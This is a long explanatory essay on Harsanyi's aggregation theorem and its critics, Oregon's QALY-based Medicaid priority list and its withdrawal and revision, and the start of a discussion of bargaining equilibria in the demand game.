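In both tosses, Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. Each is therefore indifferent between the tosses, so by the third premise the observer must be too. The first toss has an expected score of half of x. The expected score of the second is half the score of "apple for Ann, coconut for Bob" plus half the score of "coconut for Ann, strawberry for Bob". Because the observer is indifferent, the two expected scores are equal, so x is the sum of those two outcomes' scores. In each of those outcomes, only one person gets a treat.

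Bob gets a coconut either way, so the observer must agree with Ann that her apple is as good as a 60% chance of a banana. If the observer scores "banana for Ann, coconut for Bob" at w, the apple contributes 0.6w. Likewise, if the observer scores "coconut for Ann, banana for Bob" at v, the strawberry contributes 0.5v. The total is therefore x = 0.6w + 0.5v, where w and v are the weights on Ann's and Bob's utilities.

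Harsanyi's own proof also needed the assumption that every combination of individual outcomes is possible, which he did not state until 1992. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk think this assumption is harmless because moral theories can consider imaginary cases. Other mathematicians have proved the original version of the theorem without it.

### What respecting unanimity excludes

The two coin tosses also show where the argument leaves out equality. After the first toss, Ann and Bob either both have a fruit they like or are both stuck with coconuts, whereas after the second, one of them has always done better than the other. Someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself could prefer the first toss, and would then reject the Pareto premise. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, accepts that such people have a principled reason to reject it. Harsanyi's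 defenders can ask for whose sake the observer prefers the first toss, since neither Ann nor Bob does. An egalitarian may answer that the loser of the second toss will have a complaint that nobody would have after the first.

Another problem arises when people disagree about the facts. Suppose Ann and Bob are suing each other, and both would rather go to trial than settle because each is sure of winning. They agree on a trial only because at least one of them is mistaken. Economists call this spurious unanimity, and an observer has little reason to defer to it. Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain that Harsanyi's theorems hold for risk, where the probabilities are known, but don't extend to uncertainty in the ordinary sense. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) adds a second unanimity condition, that society may rank one option at least as high as another only if at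 least one person does. Under both conditions, society can take account of everybody's preferences only if they all share a single set of probabilities, which they seldom do when a public project is contested.

Unanimity can also bring in preferences that many people think an observer should ignore. Sen and Williams's Mr A cares more about what Ms B reads than about what he reads himself, so his utility includes his views about her life. *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences* (2026) develops a rule that counts only people's preferences about their own outcomes, and finds that this rule must violate the strong Pareto principle. So an observer who wants to let Ms B choose what she reads will sometimes have to overrule a preference that everyone shares.

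*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that an observer who departs only slightly from the Pareto principle still ranks options by something close to a weighted sum of utilities. To reach a very different rule, a critic has to reject unanimity in cases where something substantial is at stake.

### Diamond's coin

The economist Peter Diamond attacked the second premise in 1967, arguing that a fair observer should not satisfy independence. Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, describe a case of this kind in which a hospital has one kidney and two patients, who need it equally, would benefit equally and have waited equally long. Most people think the hospital should toss a coin. Let the kidney be worth 1 to whoever gets it:

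| | First patient's expected utility | Second patient's expected utility | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give it to the first patient | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Toss a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Adding up utilities makes flipping a coin exactly as good as giving the kidney to either patient directly, so the hospital has no reason to flip it. The independence axiom leads to the same result, because if it is equally good for either patient to get the kidney, then a lottery between those two outcomes is exactly as good as either of them.

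Diamond's example counts against many rules besides addition. With or without the coin, one patient ends up with the kidney and the other doesn't, so the worst-off rule and the sum of square roots also produce a tie if the hospital scores the final outcomes and then averages the scores. The hospital could instead calculate each patient's expected utility and compare the options by the lower of the two, which is 0 without the coin and 0.5 with it. This method favours the coin but violates independence.

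The philosopher John Broome replied that the hospital's description of the outcomes leaves out unfairness. A patient whom the hospital simply passes over goes without a kidney, just like a patient who loses a fair toss, but also suffers unfairness. *Treating Broome Fairly* sets out his theory that fairness consists in treating equal claims equally. If being passed over counts as a further loss of 0.1 for the second patient, giving the kidney away outright scores 0.9 and tossing the coin scores 1. The observer can then prefer the coin without violating any axiom.

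Bradley and Stefánsson see some truth in this reply, but point out that someone still has to specify how to redescribe the outcomes and show that this creates no contradiction. The proof relies on combining outcomes freely, which would allow a patient who is certain to have lost a fair toss, and that is hard to make sense of. The reply also resembles the rewriting of duties as outcomes. The axioms don't supply the 0.1, and an observer who sets it at zero satisfies them just as well. Broome has shown that the theorem can accommodate fairness, but somebody must decide that unfairness matters, and how much, before adding up the utilities.

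Bradley and Stefánsson prefer to treat a chance as a good in its own right. If a 50% chance of the kidney is worth 0.6 to each patient, tossing a coin has a total value of 1.2, while giving the kidney to one patient outright has a total value of 1. The hospital can then still add up utilities, but it can't appeal to Harsanyi's proof, because the patients no longer satisfy expected utility theory. It may also have to favour a biased coin if one patient values chances differently from the other, which Bradley and Stefánsson accept. A utilitarian can instead deny that the coin toss has any value of its own. Eyal argues in *Against Fair Chances* that equalising people's prospects has no intrinsic worth. This position is consistent, but accepting it means giving up a judgement that many people hold more firmly than the independence axiom.

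### Whether the utilities measure welfare

Sen, and later the economist John Weymark, accepted the mathematics but denied that it supports utilitarianism. A utilitarian wants to add amounts of welfare, whereas the utilities in the theorem represent how people rank risky options. Welfare and utility could put every outcome in the same order but with different gaps between outcomes. Suppose we can measure welfare independently, and each person's utility is the square root of their welfare. Each person then prefers 5 units of welfare for certain to an even chance of 10 or 0. An observer who adds utilities with equal weights will also prefer 5 units each for two people to 10 for one and 0 for the other, because total utility is 4.47 in the first case and 3.16 in the second, although total welfare is the same.

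This is the priority view. If the figures in the earlier example of policies A (10, 10, 10) and B (25, 5, 4) are amounts of welfare, and people have this attitude to risk, then Harsanyi's theorem supports A, but an ordinary utilitarian chooses B. The theorem can't settle the dispute between the two views.

Harsanyi's theorem connects attitudes to inequality and to risk, which might seem unrelated. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain that an impartial observer who accepts the premises must be exactly as averse to inequality in welfare as people are to risking their own welfare. A planner who wants to give the worse off more priority than this has to reject one of Harsanyi's premises, so the result is substantial even for people who aren't utilitarians.

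To get utilitarianism, one must add what Broome calls Bernoulli's hypothesis, that a prospect is better for someone exactly when its expected welfare is higher. It implies that an even chance of doubling your welfare or losing all of it is just as good for you as keeping what you have. Broome finds this implausible at first sight. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk offer some indirect support for the hypothesis. Once the observer is impartial, the theorem implies that everyone must have the same attitude to risk, and if only one attitude is possible, neutrality looks like the natural choice. But they admit it is hard to believe that everyone must share an attitude to risk.

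Harsanyi never really answered Sen. Sen wrote that there was "no obligation to talk about V-values only", meaning von Neumann and Morgenstern's numbers, when discussing welfare. Harsanyi called this a "cumbersome camouflage operation", in which people act as utilitarians while refusing the name. Greaves agrees that he missed the point, but argues that he was right to, because the objection is "a semantic storm in a teacup". She thinks that before decision theory, words like "well-being" didn't refer to one precise quantity. She compares welfare to the size of boxes in a warehouse. We can see which of two boxes is bigger, but "twice the size" could refer to the length of a side, the area of a face or the volume. If welfare is like this, Harsanyi was free to choose a precise measure and then ask whether utilitarianism was true on that measure.

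Other measures also require assumptions. Health economists sometimes ask how many years in poor health are as good as one year in good health, which assumes that the value of a life is the sum of the values of its years. Other researchers count the smallest differences in pleasure that a person can notice, and assume that these differences are equally large for everyone.

Greaves makes a good case that Harsanyi did not confuse two known quantities. But her defence is less useful to a planner, because it covers only totals of the quantity Harsanyi chose. An agency that adds up incomes, happiness ratings or health scores needs evidence that those figures match the way people rank risks before it can cite his theorem. If it cites the theorem without that evidence, it makes a hidden value commitment, because a different measure could reverse its recommendation.

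### Comparing Ann with Bob

Even if utility measures each person's welfare, nothing so far gives Ann and Bob a common unit. Suppose policy X gives Ann 1 and Bob 0, while policy Y gives Ann 0 and Bob 0.8. X has the higher total. But the ends of Bob's scale were arbitrary, and if we double all his numbers, he still ranks every prospect the same way. Y now totals 1.6, more than X. In *Other-centered ethics and Harsanyi’s Aggregation Theorem*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, compares this to football scores. From scores of 56–49 and 24–21, you can tell who won each game, but not whether the team with 56 points is better than the team with 24.

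Doubling Bob's utilities doesn't contradict the theorem, because halving his weight cancels the change. But this means the weights come from the observer's ranking. On the original scales, an observer who already thinks Y is better than X must give Bob more than 1.25 times Ann's weight, and one who thinks X is better must give him less. An observer who hasn't decided can't find the answer by adding utilities without first getting the weights from somewhere else.

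One way to supply them is to assume impartiality, meaning that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of welfare. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that this puts everyone on the same scale, but it helps only if we can tell when Ann and Bob are at the same level. Harsanyi had another argument, in which the observer imagines having an equal chance of being anyone, with that person's tastes as well as circumstances. Rawls later used a similar device but arrived at a rule favouring the worst off, because he rejected standard decision theory for the people making the choice. But Harsanyi's observer has to judge whether being Ann with an apple is better than being Bob with a strawberry, which is the comparison we lacked.

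Broome suggests that the theorem itself can give meaning to comparisons between people's benefits. On his view, when we judge that a benefit to Bob counts for more than a benefit to Ann, we also settle which benefit is larger. The philosopher Jake Nebel mentioned this view in a comment on Karnofsky's essay, but he argued in a 2022 paper that the theorem neither presupposes nor implies such comparisons, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree. Broome's proposal would make equal weighting correct by definition. That seems too easy, because a planner who cared too little about Bob could then describe the neglect as a finding that Bob's benefits were small.

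### Karnofsky's beach days

For Karnofsky, the theorem is a reason to accept conclusions that he too finds uncomfortable. He wants an ethics that is about other people's interests instead of his own feelings, and he thinks Harsanyi's premises express this. Karnofsky, in *Defending One-Dimensional Ethics*, has a utilitarian version of himself argue with a non-utilitarian one about four buttons:

- Button 1 gives one person a day at the beach.
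- Button 1A gives 100 million people a day at the beach, but has only a 1-in-100-million chance of working.
- Button 2 gives a second person a few hours at the beach.
- Button 3 saves the second person from a 1-in-100-million risk of dying young.

Button 1 is better than button 2, because a day is better than a few hours. Button 2 is better than button 3, because the second person would prefer it. Hardly anyone would refuse to drive about two and a half miles to the beach, though the drive carries roughly the same risk of death as the one in button 3. Button 1A is as good as button 1, he argues, if we imagine 100 million people who don't know which of them button 1 would benefit, since either button gives each of them the same chance. So button 1A is better than button 3. Both involve the same tiny probability, and if we remove it from both, 100 million days at the beach outweigh one early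 death.

The argument is strong because people who find its conclusion monstrous do accept the small risks. But a driver who takes the risk also gets the day out, while the person who dies in the final comparison gets nothing. This is Rawls's complaint about the separateness of persons, and Harsanyi's theorem resolves it only for someone who accepts the premises. Karnofsky needs the independence axiom to go from a minute risk of death to a certain one, and the same axiom made the hospital's coin pointless. Anyone who rejects the axiom because of the coin case can reject it here too. A critic who keeps it has to find fault with another step, and most of the other steps seem reasonable.

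Karnofsky acknowledges that the Pareto premise leaves out moral considerations such as whether someone keeps a promise. Suppose that if Ann breaks a promise to Bob, she ends up with 50 and he with 10, and if she keeps it, she gets 10 and he gets 20. In a second case, they find a useful object and no promise is involved. If Ann takes it, she has 49.9 and Bob has 10, and if Bob takes it, she has 10.1 and he has 20. Ann does slightly better by breaking the promise than by taking the object, and Bob does equally well either way. Ann also does slightly better if Bob takes the object than if she keeps the promise, and Bob again does equally well either way. Under the Pareto premise, an observer who would give the object to Ann must therefore also want her to break the promise. Karnofsky is surer that breaking promises is wrong than that it generally has bad consequences. He therefore recommends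 what he calls "thin utilitarianism", mainly for choices that people regard as good but optional, such as where to donate.

Karnofsky illustrates how much adding up utilities can matter by imagining a donor with $1 billion, who can prevent a child's death from malaria for every $2,000 spent on bednets or give an American student a much better education for every $15,000. If the bednets never become less effective, his utilitarian self says the donor should spend everything on them, since a million people who each get the same benefit count exactly a million times as much as one. On this view, wanting to support several causes is about the donor's feelings. His other self remains uneasy, and Karnofsky says he has "very mixed feelings" about the matter.

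None of this advice follows from Harsanyi's premises alone. They imply only that a certain kind of observer ranks prospects as if adding weighted utilities. Karnofsky himself decides that poor people abroad, farm animals and people who may live in the future all count, and assumes that preventing malaria or improving conditions on farms really benefits them. He also chooses the weights by judgement, because he doubts that anyone has a satisfactory common unit, and expects the main conclusions to hold for any weights that are "ballpark reasonable". That is plausible when all the beneficiaries are human, but harder to accept when some aren't. Suppose a donation could help either one person or 120 chickens by a comparable amount. Harsanyi's theorem is equally consistent with giving each chicken 1% of a person's weight, which favours the chickens by 1.2 to 1, and with giving each 0.8%, which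 favours the person by 1 to 0.96.

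## Oregon's health-care list: a cost-effectiveness ranking that its authors withdrew

Anyone who applies Harsanyi's theorem must choose a measure of welfare and the weights. Officials in Oregon had to choose both when they set out in 1989 to rank nearly every medical treatment by importance. They wanted the ranking for Medicaid, the US programme that uses federal and state money to pay for poor people's health care.

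Two years earlier the state legislature had stopped Medicaid from paying for organ transplants, planning to spend the money on prenatal care for about 1,200 women and basic care for 1,800 children. Coby Howard, a seven-year-old with leukaemia, then needed a bone marrow transplant. He died while his family was trying to raise $100,000 for it, and the case drew wide publicity. John Kitzhaber, an emergency doctor and president of the state senate, responded with a plan to insure everyone below the poverty line and pay for this by covering fewer treatments, dropping the least effective first (Bodenheimer 1997, *The Oregon Health Plan*). A Health Services Commission of five doctors, a nurse, a social worker and four consumers would rank the treatments. The legislature would decide how far down the list to fund but could not change the order.

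### The price of a healthy year

The commission ranked condition-treatment pairs, such as appendicitis treated by removing the appendix. For its first draft, in May 1990, it gave each pair a score:

C / (NB × D)

C is the cost of the treatment, NB (net benefit) is the improvement in the patient's quality of life on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (perfect health), and D is the number of years the benefit lasts. Multiplying NB by D gives the number of quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) the treatment adds. Each year of life is weighted by its quality, so two years at 0.5 count the same as one year at 1. The commission's score is the cost of adding one QALY, and the pairs with the lowest cost ranked highest. A 1992 report by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), then a research agency of the US Congress, explains the formula, and *Support for SB1508, banning Quality Adjusted Life Years in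 the Prioritized List* (Terdal, 2024) reprints the report.

The commission took costs mainly from Medicaid records. Panels of clinicians estimated how long each benefit would last and what health state patients would be in after five years, with and without treatment. The possible outcomes were death, perfect health and up to three states in between. The commission asked the public to value the states in between.

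The commission adapted the Quality of Well-Being scale, which the psychologist Robert Kaplan and his colleagues had based on interviews with San Diego residents in the 1970s. *Oregon's Survey of Public Health-State Preferences* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1992) describes the Oregon version. In early 1990, interviewers made about 4,500 calls to random telephone numbers and completed 1,001 interviews. They asked people to imagine living the rest of their lives with one of 23 symptoms or a combination of six limitations on what they could do. People rated each from 0, "as bad as death", to 100, good health. If someone rated the best possible health at 90 and having trouble talking at 72, the 18-point difference was that person's estimate of how much the symptom lowers well-being. The commission averaged these differences and divided by 100.

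OTA works through the example of surgery for chronic middle-ear infection:

| Patient's state after five years | Value | Chance without surgery | Chance with surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead | 0 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Trouble learning or remembering, and limited recreation | 0.571 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Ear pain or trouble hearing | 0.783 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Perfect health | 1 | 0.50 | 0.91 |

The survey put the loss from trouble learning at 0.367 and the loss from limited recreation at 0.062, which leaves 0.571 out of 1. Multiplying each outcome's value by its probability and adding the results gives 0.721 without surgery and 0.962 with it, a net benefit of 0.241. The commission expected the benefit to last 69 years, so the operation adds 0.241 × 69 = 16.63 QALYs. At a cost of $1,500, that is $90.20 per QALY.

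This is the consequentialist formula from the start of the report with cost added, and it contains several value judgements. A QALY counts the same whoever receives it and whenever they receive it, so a benefit 69 years from now gets as much weight as one next year. The values are the public's average ratings of health states that most of the raters had never experienced.

### The draft and its replacement

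The draft ranked tooth caps at about the same level as surgery for appendicitis and for ectopic pregnancy, a pregnancy outside the womb that can kill the mother. Baron and Ubel report in *Revising a priority list based on cost-effectiveness* (2001) that the commissioners found this unacceptable and never sent the draft to the legislature. In *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon* (2007), DiPrete and Coffman, who both worked on the plan, recall that the ranking conflicted with the judgement of every commissioner, doctor or not. The commissioners also objected to the ranking of treatment for teeth that thumb-sucking had pushed out of line.

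Two treatments can rank together even when one does much more good per patient. Baron and Ubel give the example of one treatment that costs $100 and adds 0.01 QALYs and another that costs $10,000 and adds one. Both cost $10,000 per QALY, so the money for treating one patient with the expensive treatment could treat 100 with the cheap one. In the same way, the draft equated an appendix operation with a large number of tooth caps. A commissioner could understand this and still object that no number of caps makes up for a death. Karnofsky's beach days example also raises the question of whether enough small benefits can make up for a death.

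The draft was probably more than twice as long as the list that replaced it. According to OTA, which analysed the commission's data, clinicians first put together about 1,600 pairs, and the commission merged these into the 709 that it published on May 1, 1991. Baron and Ubel say the draft had 709 pairs, but that figure belongs to the later list.

For the 1991 list, the commission sorted the pairs into 17 categories and ranked the categories by how much they mattered to society, to the patient and to a basic package of care. Treatments that prevent death and bring full recovery came first, maternity care second, treatments that prevent death without full recovery third, and preventive care for children fourth. Infertility treatment was fifteenth, and treatments that do little or nothing for quality of life came last. Within each category, the commission ranked pairs by net benefit, leaving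 out cost. It then went through the list line by line and moved whatever seemed out of place. The legislature agreed to fund lines 1 to 587.

The commission had also held 47 community meetings to find out what Oregonians valued. About 1,000 people came, but around two-thirds of them worked in health care.

The line-by-line review changed the list more than the commissioners realised. The commission's staff thought that about a quarter of the pairs had moved, but OTA found that 53% had moved at least 25 lines and 24% had moved at least 100. A pair's final position had a correlation of 0.85 with its category and only 0.47 with its net benefit (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match). An outsider with the commission's data could have recalculated the draft and challenged any number in it, but could not have done the same for the 1991 list because so much of it depended on what 11 people had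 found reasonable.

The withdrawal counts against the objection that simple models replace human values. When the formula's official ranking conflicted with what the commissioners cared about, they dropped the formula. But the error was unusually easy to catch, because anyone can see that a tooth cap is less urgent than an appendix operation. They might well have kept a formula that misplaced two obscure heart treatments.

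### Three explanations

David Hadorn, a physician, blamed the draft's failure on the cost-effectiveness method itself. People feel a duty to save those whose lives are in danger, even when the money would do more measurable good elsewhere. Ethicists call this the rule of rescue, and the publicity over Coby Howard suggests that the feeling is real. Hadorn's is an omission objection, because the formula gives heavy weight to lives saved but leaves out the extra priority that people give to rescue.

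Hadorn's explanation only partly fits the 1991 list. The commissioners put life-saving treatment with full recovery at the top, but they also ranked maternity care and children's check-ups above treatment for chronic fatal diseases. Most people who get a check-up are in no danger, so the commissioners were following something broader than a duty to rescue.

A modeller could also try to add the missing priority to the formula. Baron and Ubel describe someone who thinks a condition is halfway between death and normal health, which gives it a value of 0.5, but who would rather save 25 lives than cure 100 people of it. To reflect that preference, a formula for spending public money would have to give the condition a value of at least 0.75, so curing it would count for 0.25 or less instead of 0.5. Researchers can ask for such judgements directly with a method called the person trade-off. This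 resembles rewriting duties as outcomes, because the number represents a priority the respondent already had.

David Eddy, a physician and health policy analyst, blamed bad data and a misapplied method. For the ear operation, for example, 15 per cent of untreated patients were assumed to die within five years, which seems far too high for chronic ear infections. If untreated patients died no more often than treated ones, and those no longer counted as dead were in perfect health, the net benefit would fall from 0.241 to 0.101 and the cost per QALY would rise from $90 to about $215.

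OTA found many other problems in the 1991 figures. Its medical reviewers checked 35 pairs and thought the net-benefit estimates for 22 were hard to justify from published evidence. The clinicians' five-year horizon hid the value of treating conditions that eventually heal by themselves, such as sprains, however painful they are in the meantime. Some pairs were too broad to have a meaningful average, including one that covered both ordinary sore throats and gangrene of the tonsils.

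The survey was also unreliable. More than a third of respondents gave inconsistent answers, such as rating life in a wheelchair as worse than life in a wheelchair while also needing help to eat. On average, respondents rated stomach aches, vomiting or diarrhoea as almost as bad as a bad burn over large areas of the body, with losses of 0.370 and 0.372 of good health. They had to imagine both as permanent, which may partly explain the similar ratings, but the commission applied the same figures to temporary illnesses.

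If the draft's figures were as poor as these, Hadorn's argument is weaker than it looks, because the commissioners' dislike of a draft that didn't measure cost-effectiveness doesn't show that they disliked cost-effectiveness.

But accurate data might not have saved the draft. Capping a tooth is cheap, so an accurate ranking could still put some minor treatments next to life-saving ones. Jonathan Baron, a psychologist, and Peter Ubel, a physician, wanted to know why people object to such rankings even when the rankings come from their own answers. They suspected that people weigh both cost and benefit when asked for a number but attend mainly to benefit when looking over a list, a pattern psychologists call the prominence effect. In an earlier study, most people chose a road-safety programme that would save 100 lives for $55 million over one that would save 30 lives for $12 million. Others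 were asked how many lives the expensive programme would have to save to be equally attractive. They usually gave a number above 100, which implies that they considered the cheaper programme better.

Baron and Ubel ran three experiments and repeated the last one with a change. Online volunteers judged 16 treatments, from a bandage for a sprained ankle ($50) to a liver transplant ($100,000). They then saw the treatments ranked according to their own answers, with the costs shown, and could mark any that seemed to be ranked too high or too low.

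In the first experiment, 70 people rated how much good each treatment did at a given cost, where 100 meant as much good as preventing a death for free. A tenfold increase in cost lowered the rating by only about 2.5 points. When they saw the resulting list, 23 people changed nothing. The other 47 tended to move expensive treatments up, but the average correlation between cost and upward moves was only 0.11.

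The second experiment, with 66 people, tested whether the ratings were distorted, since people tend to exaggerate minor problems on such scales. In an earlier study by Ubel and colleagues, people rated life with a harmless cyst on the hand that hurts about once a month at 92 out of 100 on average. Taken literally, that rating implies that curing 13 such cysts does more good than preventing one death. Baron and Ubel therefore asked people, before half of the ratings, whether the treatment did more or less than half as much good as preventing a death. This lowered the ratings, and people's changes to the list tended to move it towards these more careful ratings (an average correlation of 0.12), so some of the changes probably corrected bad ratings. The correlation between cost and upward moves was 0.09.

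In the third experiment, 74 people judged only the benefits, and Baron and Ubel divided by cost themselves, as Oregon had. People judged benefits both by rating them and by the person trade-off, which asked how many lives saved would be as good as treating 100 people. After Baron and Ubel excluded people who seemed to have misunderstood the trade-off, the tendency to move expensive treatments up was much stronger. The average correlation was 0.40 for lists based on ratings and 0.43 for lists based on the trade-off. The trade-off was meant to capture priorities that ordinary ratings miss, but people were just as keen to revise the lists it produced. Baron and Ubel then repeated the experiment with 70 new people and put the number of patients first, so that the line for hearing aids began "1000 cases of". The correlations were 0.44 and 0.47, so making the numbers more visible did not weaken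 the tendency.

These results show that people's ratings conflict with their reactions to the resulting list, but not that the reactions are wrong. The expensive treatments were mostly for serious conditions, so a person who moved them up might have been neglecting cost, following the rule of rescue, or correcting an inflated rating for something trivial. Suppose someone rates the $50 bandage at 5 and emergency treatment for a heart attack, which cost $1,000 in the experiment, at 95. Dividing by cost puts the bandage slightly ahead, at 0.100 points per dollar against 0.095. Most people would want to change that order, and the most likely error is that the bandage's rating of 5 is too high.

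Baron and Ubel accept that the rule of rescue may play a part and that their volunteers were not the people who protest about real lists. They still conclude that officials who dislike a ranking should redo the procedure that generated it instead of moving items by hand. This is good advice if the problem is careless reading, but if the procedure leaves out something people care about, repeating it more carefully won't fix the omission.

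Oregon's own commissioners don't fit the theory well either. Cost played no part in the 1991 list until the commissioners reviewed it line by line. They then moved 15 of the 25 pairs costing $100,000 or more down by at least 100 lines. OTA found that 62% of the pairs costing less than $1,000 moved up and 35% moved down. The commissioners were therefore paying attention to cost while looking at a list. This doesn't refute the experiments, because the commissioners had spent two years on the subject and were starting from a different kind of ranking, but it makes neglect of cost a doubtful explanation of what happened in 1990.

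### The disability objection

Oregon needed federal permission to change its Medicaid programme. On August 3, 1992, Louis Sullivan, the US Secretary of Health and Human Services, refused it. His department had concluded that the 1991 list was based in substantial part on the premise that a disabled person's life is worth less than another person's, which would violate the new Americans with Disabilities Act.

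The department objected mainly to the telephone survey, which in its view "quantifies stereotypic assumptions about persons with disabilities". People without a disability generally think living with it is worse than disabled people report, and the commission had noticed this in its own results. Oregon replied that the survey had only a limited effect on the list. The department pointed out that, by Oregon's own analysis, replacing the survey's values with a constant 0.5 would move more than 120 treatments by at least 30 places, and one by 161.

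OTA tried a narrower change, using only the answers of people who had experienced each symptom or limitation. If the commission had ranked strictly by net benefit within its categories, this change would have moved 45 pairs by ten lines or more. Six pairs would have changed coverage status, three in each direction. The choice of whom to ask was therefore a value commitment that affected who got treatment, though only for a few conditions.

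The survey's values for severe disability are harder to defend. Oregonians thought that being in bed or in a wheelchair controlled by someone else took away 0.560 of good health, compared with 0.077 on Kaplan's scale. Kaplan's respondents had rated complete cases that combined a limitation with a symptom, so the symptom could account for much of the loss. Oregonians rated the limitations without any symptom, and the commission then subtracted for symptoms as well, which probably counted some of the loss twice. A patient in such a wheelchair who also needs help to eat (0.106) and has trouble learning or remembering (0.367) would lose 1.033 in total. This patient's life would have a value of −0.033, slightly worse than death, so saving it would count as a small harm.

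The department also objected to parts of the list that had nothing to do with the survey. Liver transplants for alcoholic cirrhosis were on line 690, so they weren't covered, while transplants for other cirrhosis were on line 366, although OTA noted that the success rates were similar. The commissioners had also considered "quality of life" and "ability to function" when they ranked the categories and moved items by hand. The list therefore still reflected the judgement that the federal lawyers disliked, even though the commission had withdrawn the formula. It put saving people who would recover fully in the first category and saving those who wouldn't in the third.

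Bodenheimer calls the grounds for the refusal "somewhat questionable", and reports that some Oregonians suspected President George Bush of not wanting to be known as the "rationing president" in an election year. The commission removed the survey data and reranked the pairs by a different method, but 85% of them stayed in almost the same position. The Clinton administration approved this version in March 1993. DiPrete and Coffman say that without most measures of health outcomes, the commissioners relied more on their own judgement, which brought many of the public's values back into the list. After federal lawyers objected to a value judgement that anyone could look up in a table, the commission thus produced a list that relied more on unwritten judgements.

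The general objection to QALYs is that they give less value to extending a disabled person's life, and it applies even if the survey behind the health scores is sound. The Health Evidence Review Commission, which now maintains the list, illustrates this with a $100,000 treatment that extends life by ten years. A patient with no disability gains ten QALYs, at $10,000 each. A patient whose existing disability gives a health score of 0.5 gains only five, at $20,000 each. If disabled people did the scoring and gave their own health 0.9, each QALY would cost about $11,100, which is much closer to $10,000 but still higher. Oregon ranked treatments, not patients, so someone in a wheelchair had the same claim to an appendix operation as anyone else. The objection applied to Oregon's list where a condition was itself disabling or a treatment left patients disabled.

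A planner could avoid the problem by counting only years of life, but then a hearing aid or a treatment for chronic pain would have no value. In a 2023 letter, the Oregon Health Authority, the state's health agency, described quality of life as an important outcome, especially for people with disabilities, and said that its data come mostly from patients' own reports before and after treatment. A planner could also count every added year of life in full and use quality scores only for treatments that improve health. A year with a disability would then count as a full year when a treatment extends life, but as half a year when a treatment cures the disability. This is inconsistent if the score measures how good the year is for the patient. It makes sense to someone who thinks that a person's claim to be kept alive shouldn't depend on their health, but that is a view about what people owe each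 other, and it can't be derived from a health score.

### The list in use, and its end

The plan started on February 1, 1994. By 1997 it had added more than 100,000 people to Medicaid, and Bodenheimer found that serious complaints about the list had become rare. The plan covered dental care and organ transplants, which Medicaid patients in Oregon had previously gone without, and most of what it left out did little good. Doctors sometimes chose a diagnosis above the line for a patient whose illness fell below it. Most patients belonged to health plans that received a fixed payment per member, and the plans' medical directors often approved treatments the list excluded. These approvals brought the rule of rescue back into coverage decisions without changing the ranking. One director paid for a $75,000 bone marrow transplant for a nine-year-old with a brain tumour, although the treatment was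 unproven.

In 2006 the commission adopted a formula again. It scored each pair for its effect on healthy years of life, suffering, other people and vulnerable groups, and in some categories also for the complications it prevents. It added these scores and multiplied the total by how well the treatment works, how often patients need it, and a weight for its category. Maternity and newborn care had a weight of 100 and treatment of nonfatal conditions had a weight of 20, so a treatment for a nonfatal condition needed five times the score before weighting to rank equally. The commission used cost only to break ties. According to the Oregon Health Authority, it still adjusted the results by hand. The category weights are as much a moral judgement as anything in the 1990 draft, but the commission published them as priorities, so people who disagree can see which judgements to dispute.

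England still uses the QALY, but since 2022 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which decides which new treatments the health service should fund, has multiplied the QALYs from some treatments by 1.2 or 1.7, depending on how much future health patients would lose under existing care. A treatment that costs £34,000 per QALY counts as costing £20,000 if it qualifies for the higher weight. These explicit weights add some of what Hadorn thought was missing. They don't answer the disability objection, because if both patients in HERC's example qualified for the same weight, the disabled patient's treatment would still cost twice as much per QALY.

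In 2024 Oregon's legislature considered a bill to ban using QALYs to rank treatments, and Terdal supported it by sending legislators the 1992 federal refusal. The ban has been in force since January 2025. The ranked list will also lose its legal basis when the federal permission for it ends on January 1, 2027, less than a month from now.

Supporters of the list argue that it lets legislators see what a budget cut would remove and gives patients a consistent package of benefits that experts keep up to date. The first advantage was always smaller than Kitzhaber had hoped. Federal officials had to approve every change to the cutoff, and in 1997 they let Oregon drop three lines of the list when it had asked to drop seven. DiPrete and Coffman report an estimate that the covered part of the list accounted for about 90% of the cost of covering everything, since much of the expensive care ranks high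 and the state always pays for diagnosis.

The usual alternative is to cover whatever is "medically necessary" and let insurers' medical directors interpret the phrase. Eddy criticized Oregon's method and rejected a list as detailed as Oregon's, but according to Bodenheimer he thought that "almost anything would improve on" such vague terms. A medical director who refuses a treatment as unnecessary also judges its value, but the patient can't contest the treatment's place on a list.

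## Dividing a sum of money: theories that explain morality as an equilibrium

People sharing a dish at dinner settle who gets what in seconds, usually without discussing it. In *The Origins of Fair Play*, the economist Ken Binmore (2007) argues that the sense of fairness they rely on evolved because it helps people settle on one equilibrium when many are possible. The philosopher David Gauthier tried to show that morality consists of the terms rational, self-interested people would agree to.

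Binmore and Gauthier are not utilitarians, but like utilitarians, they use the solution of a simple model in place of moral values. That solution is an optimum for utilitarians, an equilibrium for Binmore, and a rational bargain for Gauthier.

### Five ways to split £100

Suppose Ann and Bob have a chance to share £100. Each writes down a demand. If the demands add up to £100 or less, each gets the amount they demanded. Otherwise, both get nothing. Game theorists call this the demand game.

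If Ann demands £70 and Bob £30, neither can gain by changing only their own demand. Asking for more would leave both with nothing, and asking for less would get them less. The same is true of every other division of the full £100, so all of them are equilibria. Even demands of £100 each form an equilibrium, though both people get nothing. We therefore learn almost nothing about who gets what from knowing that an outcome is an equilibrium.

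Ann and Bob need a rule for choosing among the equilibria. Let Ann's utility be the number of pounds she gets, and Bob's the square root of the number he gets. As in Harsanyi's theorem, these utilities represent attitudes to risk. Ann thinks an even chance of £100 is as good as £50 for certain, but to Bob it is only as good as £25 for certain.

| Rule | Ann's share | Ann's share if we multiply Bob's utilities by 10 |
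|---|---|---|
| Split the money equally | £50.00 | £50.00 |
| Maximise the sum of utilities | £99.75 | £75.00 |
| Maximise the lower of the two utilities | £9.51 | £61.80 |
| Maximise the product of utilities (Nash) | £66.67 | £66.67 |
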